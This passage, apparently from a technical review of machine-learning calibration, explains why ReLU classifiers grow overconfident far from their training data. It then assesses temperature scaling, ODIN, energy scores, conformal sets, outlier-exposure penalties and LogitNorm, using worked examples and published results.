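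The switch adds units and a layer, but the new classifier is still a ReLU network, and the theorem covers ReLU networks of every size and depth. The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply here because the new classifier doesn't satisfy the condition on V.

The same construction shows that a network can achieve aim (b) without becoming any less overconfident on images. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image add up to at most 3,072. With R = 3,072, the switched network gives uniform confidence to all sufficiently distant inputs but treats every possible image exactly as before. If the original network classified a picture of a house number as a truck, the switched network does too, with the same confidence.

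### Why ordinary training does not find these networks

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on a finite set of examples. The original and the switched classifier give the same probabilities on all of those examples, so they have the same loss and accuracy, and the objective does not favour the switched one.

Even if someone built the switch in at the start, training would not maintain it. On every training example s(x) is zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to M is also zero. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would still shrink M. Hein and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial step size of 0.1 for their CIFAR-10 network. With those values and plain gradient descent, M would halve about every 14,000 steps, while the loss would maintain the slopes the classifier needs on its data. Once M fell below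 L, the guarantee would no longer hold, even though the drop in M would not affect the training loss.

Training is also unlikely to start near such a network. Suppose the weights are random, with positive and negative values equally likely, and the last hidden layer has n units. Along a given ray, each unit is equally likely to end up on or off, so the chance that all n end up off is about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about one in a million for 20 units and negligible for 512. If even one unit stays on, its random output weights almost certainly give the classes different slopes. In wide networks, the exceptions to the theorem therefore have a tiny, though positive, volume.

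Rocha and colleagues separate two conditions for correct behaviour outside the data. "Representability" means that the architecture can express the right function, and "observability" means that the training data determine which function that is. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it is trained on data covering only three of them, it does not reproduce the other forty-seven. The function |x| has only one corner, and a network trained on an interval containing that corner extends the function with almost no error. The switch is representable but not observable, because all of its bends lie outside the data.

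Their experiments also show where the bends go. They fitted ReLU networks with 12 hidden units to the curve x², using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced points. The number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell by a factor of about eight. More data improved the placement of the bends inside the training range. Outside that range there are no data points to fit with another bend, so the last affine piece continues.

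Gradient descent also tends to make a network's output continue in a nearly straight line beyond the training data, as Xu and colleagues found in networks that predict numbers. In a classifier, the loss even encourages overconfidence to some extent, because it keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, and steeper growth in an outer region is one way to increase that lead for an example there.

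Training occasionally produces a flat tail by accident. Rocha and colleagues fitted 15 GELU networks to x², and all but one grew on both sides. The exception had ended up with only positive input weights, so all its units approached zero on the left and the network's output returned to its bias. It also had the worst fit among the networks of its width.

Ulmer and Cinà expect trained networks to rarely violate their condition that V has no zero entries, because ReLU networks are less prone to vanishing gradients, a training problem in which the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. This argument is plausible for regions that contain training examples, but weaker for empty outer regions, where no error signal arises.

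### Constrained weights and other output rules

The theorem does rule out a guarantee for unconstrained ReLU networks. Even if such a network does well on its training and test data, we can't conclude that its confidence stays below 1 far from that data. In the switched classifier, whether confidence stays below 1 depends only on whether M is above or below L, which affects no example in the data.

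A guarantee becomes possible if the weights are constrained. In the diamond network, a designer could fix the first-layer weights, write each second-layer weight as −exp(q), and train q, so that gradient descent could never make the weight positive. In the switched classifier, the designer could compute an upper bound on L from the sizes of the weight matrices and keep M above it. Either constraint would resolve, at least in principle, the question that Hein and colleagues called completely open. Later sections describe published methods that use related ideas, including neurons that respond only within a bounded region and detectors with weights of a fixed sign.

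The theorem also assumes that softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Meinke and Hein's remedy keeps an ordinary ReLU classifier but changes how its output becomes a probability, so the "change in the architecture" they call for has to include that step.

The growth that causes overconfidence can be harmless under a different output rule. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting the responses of single cells, restates a theorem about a model called NatPN, in which a ReLU network turns the input into a list of features and a probability density over those features determines the amount of evidence for the model's prediction. The proof starts from the same lemma as Hein and colleagues' proof, so the features eventually follow an affine function along any ray. If the rows of the function's matrix V are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the features go to infinity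 for almost every input. Because the density has bounded derivatives, it falls to zero there, and the evidence falls with it.

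## Can rescaling the confidence after training remove it?

The switch in the previous section added units to a trained network. A simpler and much more popular method changes only how the network's logits become probabilities. It works very well on inputs similar to the training data, but far from that data, a fixed rescaling only moves the overconfidence farther out.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

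Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 of the cat picture become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The confidence approaches 1/K as T grows and 1 as T approaches zero. The order of the classes never changes, so the accuracy stays the same.

To choose T, a developer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and finds the value that gives their true labels the highest probability. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, takes one class's score minus the other's, z, and outputs the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))), with a and b fitted the same way.

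Guo and colleagues measured the benefit with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Temperature scaling cut this error from 16.5% to 1.3% for their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. A more flexible variant, matrix scaling, multiplies the logits by a K × K matrix and adds an offset to each. It raised the CIFAR-100 error to 25.5%, because its thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out examples.

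These results assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

### Why a fixed temperature leaves the limit at 1

Along almost every ray, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others grows without limit. Dividing the logits by a fixed T > 0 does not stop that growth, so the probability of the top class still tends to 1.

The theorem leads to the same conclusion. Dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by T, so the result is another ReLU network. Its V has identical rows only if the original V did.

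In the earlier two-class example, A's lead over B was 0.2x − 1. With temperature T, the confidence reaches 1 − ε at

x = 5 + 5T ln((1 − ε)/ε)

| T | 99% confidence at x = | 99.9% confidence at x = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 51 | 74 |
| 10 | 235 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 22,981 | 34,539 |

The network reaches a given confidence at exactly T times the original distance from the tie at x = 5, so T = 2 roughly doubles how far out that confidence first appears.

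The same argument covers Platt scaling as long as a is positive (a negative a would reverse the predictions). Matrix scaling also produces another ReLU network, whose confidence approaches 1 unless the matrix cancels the differences between the steepest logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes the predicted class. So no linear method can keep the confidence from approaching 1 and still guarantee the original predictions.

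Some nonlinear methods change the limit, though not usefully. Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies 990 of the 1,000 held-out examples in its top bin. Every sufficiently distant input then falls into that bin and receives a confidence of 0.99. This technically meets aim (a), but the hospital's software would still report every such scan automatically.

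### What happened on scaled noise

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested temperature scaling on inputs far from the training data. For each of four image collections, they trained a two-class network on the two classes that were hardest for a network to tell apart. The far-away inputs were 2,000 images of uniform noise multiplied by 100. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

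| Source of the two classes | MMC on familiar images | MMC on noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.2 → 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 → 90.5 | 98.9 → 97.6 | 11.3 → 11.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4 → 98.2 | 98.8 → 95.9 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 → 74.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 1.5 → 0.0 |

The ideal mean maximum confidence on noise is 50%. Temperature scaling left every value above 95%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered confidence on familiar images by 20 points but did not measurably lower confidence on noise. A Bayesian treatment of the last layer, which a later section explains, came within a point of the ideal on CIFAR-10.

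The unchanged AUROC values are expected, because with two classes confidence depends only on the size of the lead, and dividing every lead by T doesn't change their ranking. The jump on MNIST is probably a rounding effect. Confidence on the familiar digits went up, which suggests a fitted T below 1. More confidences would then round to exactly 1, creating ties, which count as half in the AUROC and pull it towards 50%.

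Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied all the classes and noise by 2,000 and repeated the test. After temperature scaling, the mean maximum confidence (MMC) on noise was 98.4% for CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for CIFAR-100.

Temperature scaling lowered confidence on some ordinary OOD images and raised it on others. The CIFAR-10 network's mean maximum confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 54.6%, but the digit network's rose from 66.3% to 75.2% on pictures of clothing. The temperature is fitted to familiar images, so a digit classifier that is slightly underconfident on digits becomes more confident on all images.

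### Thresholds, ODIN and the energy score

Other methods leave the probabilities unchanged and use the network's outputs to decide whether to reject an input. The simplest, a reject option, refuses any input whose confidence is below some threshold, such as 0.9. But confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, so inputs far enough along these rays pass any threshold below 1. Using entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, does not solve the problem. Ulmer and Cinà prove that entropy also converges to a fixed value as a single feature grows. If the network becomes certain of one class, that value is zero, which indicates no uncertainty.

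*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which combines a high temperature with a small change to the input. ODIN shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, at most 0.004 in the paper's experiments, in whichever direction raises the confidence in the predicted class. It then computes the confidence at a temperature such as 1,000 and rejects the input if the result is below a threshold. The shift tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

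ODIN greatly reduced the FPR95 on ordinary images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops of ImageNet photographs, it fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on uniform noise, it fell from 88.3% to 0.5%, but the noise's pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. ODIN helped much less with near-OOD images. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

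ODIN provably fails far from the training data. Its fixed-size shift can change the leads by only a bounded amount, while the leads grow without limit. As Hein and colleagues point out, the shift also goes towards higher confidence, which is the wrong direction for detecting these inputs. A temperature of 1,000 doesn't move the failure any farther out, because the threshold has to be set on the rescaled scores. In the two-class example without the shift, a threshold that accepts familiar inputs with a lead of 3 accepts everything beyond x = 20, whether T is 1 or 1,000.

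The energy score works differently. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, but Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use their overall level. They define the energy as

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

and reject inputs whose energy is too high. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are hard to separate, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of ordinary OOD images, the energy score cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33% without any retraining. The average AUROC barely moved, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

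Whether the energy score fails far from the training data depends on the direction. For K classes, the negative energy lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus ln K. If the largest logit rises along a ray, the energy falls without limit, and the detector accepts the input as extremely familiar. If all the logits fall, the energy rises and the detector rejects the input. With the logits 0.3x + 1 and 0.1x + 2, the energy drops from −2.3 at x = 0 to −31 at x = 100. Subtracting 0.5x from both logits leaves every probability unchanged but gives an energy of +19 at x = 100. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favour either version.

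Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This can make sense for images, because pixel values are bounded. Over an unbounded input space, however, exp(−E) must be divided by its integral to give a density, and that integral is infinite if the largest logit rises throughout an open cone of directions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary images in their experiments, so the evidence for failure far from the training data is this calculation, not a measurement.

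Hein and colleagues conclude more broadly from their theorem that techniques operating on a classifier's output cannot identify far-away inputs. This is true of any rule that always treats a larger lead as a sign of a more familiar input, but not of every rule. For example, if the largest lead on familiar data is 12, a system could reject any input with a larger lead. In the two-class example this would catch everything beyond x = 65, and in general it catches all sufficiently distant inputs along almost every ray. The rule has to use the logits, because the probabilities soon round to 1, and it misses any unfamiliar input whose lead is in the normal range.

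### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence. In a common version, the developer gives each held-out example the score 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the true class. For 90% coverage with 99 examples, the cutoff q is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

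The set is guaranteed to contain the true class with at least 90% probability, however bad the network is. This guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning that any ordering of the whole collection is equally likely. An input far from the training data breaks this assumption, and if it belongs to none of the classes, no set can contain its true class.

The sets also don't indicate that an input is far from the training data. Suppose q is 0.7, so that a class needs a probability of at least 0.3. In the two-class example, the set is {A, B} at the tie, x = 5. From about x = 9.3 onwards it is {A}, and a single-class set normally indicates an easy case. The set shrinks to a single class for any q strictly between 0 and 1, because one probability tends to 1 and the others to 0.

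Statisticians can sometimes correct for a change in the inputs by giving more weight to the held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this requires the original data to cover the region where the new inputs fall. No held-out examples resemble noise multiplied by 100, so the correction can't be used there.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

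A single temperature T can fail to improve calibration even at finite distances from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on models for satellite images. Under moderately severe cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after, because T had been fitted only to clear images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helped under mild image corruption but could worsen calibration under severe shifts.

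Several recent methods therefore give each input its own temperature T(x). Since the leads grow in proportion to the distance, the limit of the confidence depends on how fast T(x) grows. With a lead of 0.2x − 1 and a temperature of 1 + √x, the confidence still tends to 1. With 1 + x it tends to 0.55, which meets aim (a), and with 1 + x² it tends to 0.5, which meets aim (b).

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature T(x) according to how the input's confidence ranks among those of other examples. Rank has a maximum, so all sufficiently distant inputs get the same temperature as the most confident familiar examples. If that temperature is finite, confidence still approaches 1 as inputs move farther from the training data.

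*Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on 3D object detection, adjusts T(x) with an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around the input. This is more promising, because the density should fall with distance. But the strength of the adjustment is fitted on the calibration set, and fitting it there does not ensure that T(x) grows as fast as the logits far from the data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes a method by Kim and Kwon that derives T(x) from the energy score, using a set of unrelated images as well as familiar ones. Those images are also finite in number, so they do not determine how T(x) behaves arbitrarily far away either. For graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that learned temperatures for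 each node fail under shift, as ordinary temperature scaling does.

None of these fitting procedures produces a guarantee far away, but a designer can write one into the formula. Let s(x) be the switch function of the previous section, which is zero around the training data and grows in proportion to the distance outside. Set

T(x) = T₀(1 + s(x)²)

where T₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature. Near the data, nothing changes. Far away, T(x) grows with the square of the distance and the leads grow only in proportion to it, so the confidence tends to 1/K. In the two-class example, with T₀ = 1 and the switch starting at x = 10, the confidence at x = 30 is 0.503 instead of 0.993.

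Rescaling after training can therefore achieve aim (b) without changing any predicted class. It depends on the measure of distance, which the designer has to supply separately. As with the switched classifier, the rescaling need not affect any real image.

### What recalibration is good for

Recalibration makes a confidence threshold meaningful on familiar inputs. If the hospital recalibrates its software on scans from its own machines, staff can set the threshold by the error rate they will accept on ordinary scans. They can also run a separate check for unfamiliar scans, since temperature scaling does not change the network or its predictions.

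Mattei and Loureiro show, however, that if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the fit drives T towards zero and the confidence towards 1. With a small held-out set this can happen by luck, and rescaling then makes the network more overconfident. To prevent this, they suggest requiring T to be at least 1.

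## Can penalties during training remove it?

Penalties during training change the network's weights, which temperature scaling and the other methods of the previous section leave as they are. The ordinary training loss covers only the training examples, so it doesn't discourage high confidence elsewhere. A developer can add a penalty for high confidence on foreign inputs, such as noise or pictures of unrelated things. This greatly lowers confidence on many unfamiliar images, but confidence usually still approaches certainty at greater distances from the training data.

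### Three penalties

The best-known penalties all fit one formula:

total loss = average of −log p_y(x) over familiar examples + λ × average penalty over foreign inputs

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the true label y, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), a method by Hein and colleagues, uses noise images as the foreign inputs. Half are training images with shuffled pixels and half are uniform random noise. A slight blur makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a final step stretches the contrast back to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty at a noise image u is the logarithm of the confidence:

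max_k log p_k(u)

Its lowest value is −log K, at uniform confidence. With λ = 1, noise makes up half of every training batch.

A network can have low confidence at every sampled noise image and high confidence right beside one. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), by the same team, therefore penalises the most confident point in a neighbourhood of each noise image:

max of max_k log p_k(v) over all v with |v_i − u_i| ≤ 0.3 for every pixel value i

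Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a set of labelled images and an equal number of noise images.
2. From each noise image, take 40 gradient steps towards higher confidence. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.0075, and no value may end up more than 0.3 from where it started.
3. Compute the penalty at the most confident image found, add it to the ordinary loss and update the weights.

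Outlier Exposure (OE) uses real images instead of noise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from a trained classifier and train it for another ten passes through its data, adding a large set of unrelated images. For CIFAR classifiers, these came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after the removal of all CIFAR pictures. The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even split and the network's output:

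−(log p₁(u) + … + log p_K(u)) / K

with λ = 0.5 for images. It is also lowest at uniform confidence.

As the network's confidence approaches 1, the logarithm of the confidence levels off at zero, so its gradient vanishes. The OE penalty still has a gradient there because it keeps growing with the gaps between the logits.

### What the noise penalties achieved on images

Hein and colleagues trained separate networks with ordinary training, CEDA and ACET on each of four image collections. The table shows the mean maximal confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, which would ideally be 0.1 on unfamiliar images. "Altered noise" is noise changed over 200 gradient steps to raise the network's confidence.

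| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Both penalties brought the confidence on noise down to the ideal. With CEDA, however, the search still found images close to the noise on which the network's confidence was near 100%. With ACET, confidence stayed low even though the search ran five times as long at test time as in training.

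The benefit carried over to house numbers, which neither method had used in training, but not to photographs. On CIFAR-100 images, which show other objects in the same style as CIFAR-10, confidence was 0.764 with both ordinary training and ACET. The other networks followed a similar pattern. ACET lowered the house-number network's confidence on classrooms from 0.722 to 0.148, but it lowered the digit network's confidence on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. A penalty on noise helps most when the new images look very different from the training images.

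The penalties did little harm to accuracy. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. The largest increase in test error on any of the four datasets was 0.8 percentage points, for CEDA on CIFAR-100.

### Real and synthetic outliers

A classifier learns more about real images from other real images than from noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar pictures with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise but became no better at detecting anything else. Images from the web worked much better. The researchers reversed the usual roles in FPR95, defining it as the share of familiar images a system rejects when it catches 95% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Outlier Exposure (OE) cut this rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

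The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. The experiments often used only about 1% of the web collection, and using just 50,000 images made detection only negligibly worse. But detection hardly improved for a CIFAR-100 classifier when its training outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest to tell from familiar images improved detection of the most difficult cases, but made detection of noise, which is more distant from the training images, slightly worse.

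Recent benchmark results are more mixed. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with OE on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The table gives FPR95 in the usual sense, in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Trained on | Test images | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 48.2 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 31.7 | 13.1 |
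| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | near-OOD | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | far-OOD | 35.4 | 35.2 |

OE more than halved the rate on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on ImageNet-200. The near-OOD results for the two CIFAR classifiers may overstate how well OE works, because the training outliers and some of the test images come from different categories of the same collection, Tiny ImageNet.

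Wan and colleagues argue that equal class probabilities are the wrong target for many outliers, because they discard information such as a school bus's greater resemblance to a truck than to a cat. Their method instead uses the network's own prediction as the target, softened by a temperature learned during training. This improved detection, lowering the far-OOD rate for CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 46.1% and the near-OOD rate for ImageNet-200 from 52.6% to 50.8%. However, the method deliberately moves away from the uniform confidence that aim (b) requires.

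A larger gain came from scoring the features of the last hidden layer instead of the class probabilities. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fit one low-dimensional subspace to the features of familiar images and another to those of outliers, while training the network to keep the two apart. An input counts as unfamiliar if the outlier subspace reproduces its features relatively well. On the full ImageNet, this reduced the FPR95 to 36.3%, compared with 61.9% for standard OE and 75.2% for an ordinary network.

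However, the method has no guarantee far from the data. It divides each feature vector by its length before scoring. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually follow a straight line, so if they keep growing, their direction settles and the score approaches a constant, which may be on either side of the threshold.

Collected outliers have an obvious weakness, which is that someone has to find suitable ones. *GOOD* (2025), a paper on generating them, names the availability and relevance of outside data as the limit on OE. Several methods now synthesise outliers instead:

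- VOS, which *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) builds on, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and samples from its tails.
- *GOOD* steers an image generator away from the familiar classes while it is producing a picture.
- *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace some objects in street photographs with foreign ones. It trains a detector to treat these as an extra class, and the class carries over to real unfamiliar objects.

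Early synthetic outliers did poorly. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested images from a generative network of the time, the swapped FPR95 for CIFAR-10 rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same classifier with real outliers lowered it to 11.8%. Image generators have improved greatly since then, but a synthetic collection still includes only the kinds of images its maker thought to generate.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found another drawback of OE when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without it. OE improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, probably because the training outliers were natural photographs. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on pictures of the familiar classes under changed conditions. Training a classifier to give low confidence on a wide range of unusual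 pictures may also lower its confidence on unusual pictures of cats. For the hospital in the first section, this could mean more mistakes on ordinary scans from a new machine.

### The scale-factor experiment

None of these image tests uses inputs far from the training data. To test the theorem directly, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of uniform noise for each network and multiplied each image by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They then turned the scaled images back into valid ones by lowering every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

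| Trained on | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after projection, ordinary | Overconfident after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Scaling up the inputs eventually produced 99.9% confidence in the ACET networks too. The delay ranged from a factor of more than a thousand trillion on digits to none on CIFAR-100.

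The CIFAR-100 result shows most clearly that ACET's protection did not extend far beyond the range of values in its training noise. On unscaled noise, the ACET network's mean confidence was 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 classes. Its confidence did not exceed 95% on any of the projected images, so the penalty had worked among valid images. But when the same noise was scaled so that its values could exceed 1, the network reached 99.9% confidence at the same median factor as the ordinary network.

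On house numbers, a network trained with ACET remained overconfident even on some valid images. Multiplying uniform noise by 50 and projecting it back into the valid pixel range sets about 98% of its values to 1, which makes the image almost white. The network still gave half of these images a confidence above 95%. A badly overexposed photograph can look much like them.

The digit network came close to a real flat tail. With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires a lead of about 9.1 over every rival. If the lead takes a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ to grow that much, it grows by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each unit increase in that factor. If the network ran in single precision, which keeps only about seven digits, this probably isn't due to large terms cancelling exactly, because rounding errors would have produced a large lead much sooner. More likely, most of the units switch off along these rays,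 as in the diamond network described earlier.

This doesn't show that the digit network is safe in other directions. Uniform noise has no negative values, and in a large image nearly every noise ray is about 30 degrees from the ray through an all-white picture. The experiment therefore covers a small part of the input space, which the training noise also favoured.

### Why samples cannot control the outer regions

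CEDA, ACET and OE depend only on the network's outputs at points inside some bounded region. Two networks that agree throughout this region have the same total loss, however much they differ outside it.

A two-class network can have logits 10t(x) and 0, where t is the triangle function that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. If a penalty applies to inputs between 1 and 10, it is already as low as it can be, because the confidence there is exactly 0.5. Adding ReLU(x − 10) to the first logit changes nothing up to x = 10, so the training loss stays the same, but the confidence rises to 0.993 at x = 15 and 0.99995 at x = 20.

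The same trick works with any number of inputs. If we place the edge of the earlier switch function s(x) beyond all the samples and add a large enough multiple of s(x) to one logit, the network gives that class a probability near 1 at every sufficiently distant input, without changing any penalised output.

Training doesn't usually add a bend of this kind beyond the samples, but confidence can grow without one. Suppose a penalty keeps the confidence of a two-class network at or below 0.55 for all x between 1 and 10. One class's lead over the other then stays between −0.2 and 0.2, but it can still rise from one end of that range to the other. If the network has no more bends, the lead continues to rise by about 0.045 per unit, and the confidence reaches 99% near x = 109. A strong penalty over a wide region forces the slope to be small, so it can delay the growth, but the growth stops only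 if the slope is exactly zero.

Multiplying the training noise by 1,000 would widen the penalised region, but the region would still be bounded and the same argument would apply beyond it. CEDA's formula would also be a poor choice for such noise, because an ordinary network is already near-certain there and the penalty's gradient would be close to zero. The OE formula would avoid that problem.

A penalty could still push a network into one of the robust exceptions to the theorem, where units switch off in every outer region. The digit network may have moved partway towards one. But low confidence on any number of samples cannot confirm that a network has reached such an exception, so the penalty provides no guarantee. Certified training proves a bound on the confidence over a whole neighbourhood instead of searching it, but that neighbourhood is also bounded, so the proof does not cover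 points outside it.

Hein and colleagues say of their own method that even training aimed at the phenomenon "cannot prevent this". *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) likewise lists OE and ACET among the methods not proven to avoid asymptotic overconfidence. OE also fails in practice on noise multiplied by 10,000, as a later section reports.

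### Weight decay, label smoothing and LogitNorm

Some changes to training reduce overconfidence without using foreign inputs. In each case the result is still an ordinary ReLU network with a linear output layer, so the theorem still applies if its condition on V holds.

Weight decay shrinks the slopes of the logits, so confidence rises more slowly with distance from the training data, much as it does with a temperature above 1. All the networks in the scale-factor experiment used weight decay, including the ordinary ones.

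Label smoothing trains the network toward less confident targets. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each other class. The loss on a training example is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by about 4.5, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as this gap grows. But the targets apply only at the training examples. If the network meets its target at an example in an outer region where the logits have equal offsets, doubling the input doubles the gap to about 9 and raises the confidence from 0.91 to 0.999.

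Label smoothing can make even ordinary OOD images harder to detect. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that it improved accuracy and calibration but worsened OOD detection at every strength tested, and more so at higher strengths. One explanation in the paper is that smoothing treats training examples partly as outliers, because it pulls their predictions towards the even split that OE uses only for outliers.

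*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces LogitNorm, which divides the logits by τ‖z‖ before the softmax during training. Here ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector, √(z₁² + … + z_K²), and τ is a constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The loss then depends only on the logits' proportions, so training can't reduce it by scaling them up, as it can with the ordinary loss.

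At test time, Wei and colleagues leave out the division and apply the softmax to the raw logits. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over six sets of ordinary OOD images fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. The average length of the logits was 1.48 on familiar images and 0.49 on house numbers, compared with 12.80 and 10.91 after ordinary training. A direct penalty on the length also made the logits short, but about equally short for both kinds of image (1.90 and 1.74), and the FPR95 rose to 57.6%.

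The raw confidences are far too low on familiar images, with a calibration error of 67%. Temperature scaling reduces the error to 0.4%, but the fitted temperature has to be below 1, which enlarges the logits again, so confidence approaches certainty at a shorter distance from the training data.

LogitNorm's advantage depends on unfamiliar images producing logit vectors with small norms. Scaled noise normally produces large norms, because the logits of a ReLU network grow as the input is scaled up. Even on ordinary images, the benefit is uneven. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that on ImageNet LogitNorm reduced the far-OOD FPR95 from 51.5% to 31.3% but increased the near-OOD FPR95 from 65.7% to 68.6%.

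Keeping the division at test time would change the architecture and bound the logits, but with ten classes and τ = 0.04 the confidence could still reach 0.99999999997.

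## What do bounded outputs guarantee?

Dividing the logits by their length, as LogitNorm does during training, is one of several ways to keep a network's outputs within fixed limits. If the limits hold for every input, no input can make the network certain, so the network meets aim (a) whatever its training data. But the limits have to allow high confidence on familiar inputs, so they also allow it on unfamiliar ones. Low confidence far from the training data requires features that fade to zero with distance.

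### How much confidence a bound allows

Suppose every logit lies between −B and B. The most confident output has one logit at B and all the others at −B, which is a lead of 2B. The softmax formula then gives

confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−2B))

To reach a given confidence on its training data, the classifier therefore needs B to be at least as large as the value this table lists for that confidence.

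| Classes | 90% confidence | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

With ten classes and B = 3.4, the network can be 99% confident about a clear photograph of a cat and just as confident about noise multiplied by 10,000. If the hospital's software had ten classes and B were below 2.2, no scan could reach the threshold of 0.9, so the doctor would have to review every scan. With a larger B, the bound would not ensure that the doctor reviews scans far from the training data.

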